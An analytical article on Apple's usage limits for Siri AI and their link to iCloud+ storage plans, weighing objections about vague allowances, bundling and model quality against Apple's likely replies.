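Other companies also limit AI that runs on servers. Viticci wasn't surprised that Apple had followed the rest of the industry, and joked that people might one day beg Ternus to reset their Siri allowance, as OpenAI's customers beg its employee Thibault Sottiaux to reset theirs. The blog Gotechtor accepted that every AI company has to control its costs, but found it notable that Apple had attached the limit to a subscription people bought for storage.

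Unlike a company whose main product is a chatbot, Apple has already sold the customer a phone or a computer. Those sales give Apple another source of money for AI, but they also give customers a reason to feel they have already paid.

### A multiple of an unknown number

Many people object that Apple asks them to pay for a multiple of the free allowance without saying how large that allowance is. AppleInsider described it as "a quite vague amount", and Hackett asked how large the limits are and answered, "Who knows!"

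The table separates what Apple has published as a number from what it has left open.

| What a buyer might want to know | Published as a number | Left vague |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the United States | $0.99 to $59.99 a month | |
| Storage | 50 GB to 12 TB | |
| Increase in the AI limit | 2, 5, 10 or 20 times | Each multiple is "up to" |
| Free daily allowance | | "Generous" for Siri AI |
| How much of the allowance one request uses | | May vary with complexity |
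| Lowest allowance on a busy day | | No minimum |
| Home cameras with AI features | 1, 2 or 5 (September figures) | May change over time |

Apple sells iCloud storage in gigabytes, so a customer with 150 GB of photos can see that 50 GB is too little and 200 GB is enough. The same customer can't make that comparison for Siri AI, because Apple describes the higher limits as two or five times a standard limit without saying how large the standard is.

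Apple can reasonably reply that storage is easy to measure, while Siri requests vary so much that a single number could mislead people. If Apple promised 20 requests and one question used four, customers would complain about that instead. Buyers also don't need to predict their use, because they can try the free allowance and upgrade only if they keep running out. The plans are monthly, so a wrong guess isn't very expensive.

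This reply is weaker for images. When Apple announced the limits in June, a commenter on the MacRumors forum hoped Apple would state them as a number of images per day, week or month, because this would be much easier to understand than tokens. Apple could publish an image limit even if it kept the Siri AI limit flexible.

Apple could also publish a minimum, such as a number of advanced requests that every device would get even on the busiest day, and still allow more at quiet times. The usage terms currently let Apple change the limits whenever it wants.

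Some customers expect Apple to use that freedom against them. One reader of MacRumors' July report predicted that Apple would get people hooked on its AI and then raise prices as far as it could. Apple hasn't raised the price of any iCloud+ plan because of AI, but lowering the free allowance could have much the same effect, and leaked figures suggest a large cut in iOS 27.3. If Apple published the allowance, people could at least see when it changed.

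The objection is mostly right. People who try the service first can find out whether today's allowance is enough for them, but not what they will get next month.

### Buying storage to get more AI

Someone with 3 GB of files who asks Siri difficult questions all day has to buy at least 200 GB of storage to get a higher limit, and 12 TB to get the highest one. They may have no use for the extra storage.

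The case for the arrangement is that the first step up costs only $2.99 a month and many people already need the storage. Subscribers also avoid a separate AI bill and can share the plan with their family.

Apple may also have a sound economic reason to sell higher AI limits and storage together. An AI-only plan would attract mostly heavy users, so its price would have to cover their use. A storage plan has many subscribers who rarely use the AI features, and their payments help cover the cost of those who use them heavily.

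Suppose 100 people have their own 2 TB plans, and each plan adds 80 requests a day, as the leaked figures suggest. Ten people use all their extra requests and the rest use none. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per request, each of the ten costs Apple $2.40 a month. The average across all 100 subscribers is 24 cents a month.

But the example also supports the other side. If heavy use cost only $2.40 a month, Apple could sell an AI-only plan for $4 or $5 at a profit, and the person with 3 GB of files would save about half the 2 TB plan's $9.99 price. If each request cost a full cent, heavy use would cost $24 a month and the storage plan would be a bargain for that person. Without knowing Apple's costs, nobody outside the company can say whether the arrangement overcharges people who don't need storage.

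Others think the real aim is to get people onto a paid plan. A forum commenter complained that Apple had kept free iCloud storage at 5 GB for over a decade to push people into entering a credit card number. Other commenters replied that AI isn't free. Both points can be true, because running the models costs Apple money and it has chosen to recover some of that in a way that also sells storage.

One comment from June shows how easily people can misjudge what a larger plan includes. The writer and his wife each had a nearly full 50 GB plan for £0.99 a month, and he wondered whether they should share a 200 GB plan instead. Judging by the price, they live in the United Kingdom, where Apple later said that iCloud+ plans wouldn't raise the Siri AI limit. The couple would have gained storage and perhaps a higher limit for pictures, but no extra Siri requests.

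Competition law might explain why Apple blocked the increase in some places, because regulators sometimes object when a company makes people buy one product to get another. Such a complaint would have obvious weaknesses, since anyone with a supported device gets Siri AI without buying storage, and people can use other companies' assistants. But no other company can sell extra Siri AI requests.

In July, Cook described talks with the European Commission in which Apple sought an arrangement that would let it offer Siri AI on the iPhone and iPad in the European Union, where the rules for those devices don't cover the Mac. The talks weren't about the link between AI use and storage, and Cook didn't mention it.

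### Siri AI as part of the phone

Gotechtor objects that Apple spent a year presenting its AI as an iPhone feature rather than something that needed a subscription, and that customers who bought a phone on that understanding may feel Apple has changed the deal.

Apple uses Siri AI to promote its hardware. In the November results, Ternus said the new iPhones and Macs, "together with the all-new Siri AI", made an incredible lineup for the holidays. Cook said in July that Apple had created the world's best hardware for AI.

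Apple also accounts for Siri AI as part of what the customer buys. When it sells an iPhone, it attributes part of the price to included services, such as Maps and Siri, and records that part as revenue gradually over the life of the device. Parekh said in November that Apple would now do the same for Siri AI.

Apple hasn't said how much it sets aside for Siri AI. If it set aside $12 for a phone that lasts four years, the owner would have paid 25 cents a month for the assistant. At a tenth of a cent per request, that would cover about eight requests a day.

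The accounting supports the objection, since it means that the price of the phone includes Siri AI. But Apple can include a service and still limit it, as it does with iCloud storage, so the accounting doesn't show that buyers have paid for unlimited use.

Apple can also point out that it disclosed in June, three months before it released iOS 27, that some features would have limits. Anyone who bought a phone after that could have known about the limits, but not how low they would be, and Apple didn't confirm until September that Siri AI would have one. People who bought an iPhone 16 or 17 before June had no warning, but they also bought it before Apple announced Siri AI.

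TechRadar's *Apple just confirmed Siri AI will have usage limits* calls Siri AI "remarkably good" as an assistant across Apple's devices, but warns that a limit could seriously hinder it. The concern seems fair, because people rely on an assistant that is there when they need it, and they may not get into the habit of using one that might stop handling complicated requests partway through the day. Simple requests such as setting a timer will still work, but the old Siri could already handle those.

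Another forum commenter asked why Apple doesn't let customers run its advanced models on their own computers, with a setting to choose between the device and the cloud. The large models don't fit in a phone's memory, but that explanation is less convincing for an expensive Mac. Cook told investors that customers were linking several Mac Studios, Apple's powerful desktop computers, to run some of the most advanced models locally, and Parekh said that Disney used Macs to reduce its cloud AI costs.

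Most households own nothing close to a group of Mac Studios, and Apple may not want to distribute copies of its best models. But the owner of a Mac with plenty of memory could reasonably ask for a larger local model in return for using Apple's servers less, which would also save Apple money.

### Are the models good enough to pay for?

Viticci finds it "a little funny" that people have to worry about limits on models he calls quite bad compared with anything else at the frontier of AI. He links to a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, but gives no score for any Apple model.

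Apple's published tests don't show whether Viticci is right, because they compare its models only with other Apple models. If Subramanya is right that AFM 3 Cloud Pro matches the best Gemini models, Viticci's remark is too harsh for that model. But Subramanya is an Apple executive describing an Apple product, and most Siri AI questions that need a server probably go to the ordinary AFM 3 Cloud.

A general ranking also doesn't fully show how useful an assistant is. A stronger model may write a better essay, but it can't find the address of Annika's party without access to the person's messages and apps. TechRadar praised the assistant as a whole, and someone who mainly wants help with messages and appointments may reasonably prefer it to a more capable chatbot.

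The complaint is stronger for people deciding whether to upgrade. One MacRumors reader was glad that Siri finally worked and liked asking it when his mother's flight would arrive, but said that for $10 a month he might just look it up himself. People who want long answers, research or help with programming may get more for their money from another company, if Viticci is right about the models. The extra Siri requests are worth most to people who already depend on Siri AI to handle their messages, files and apps.
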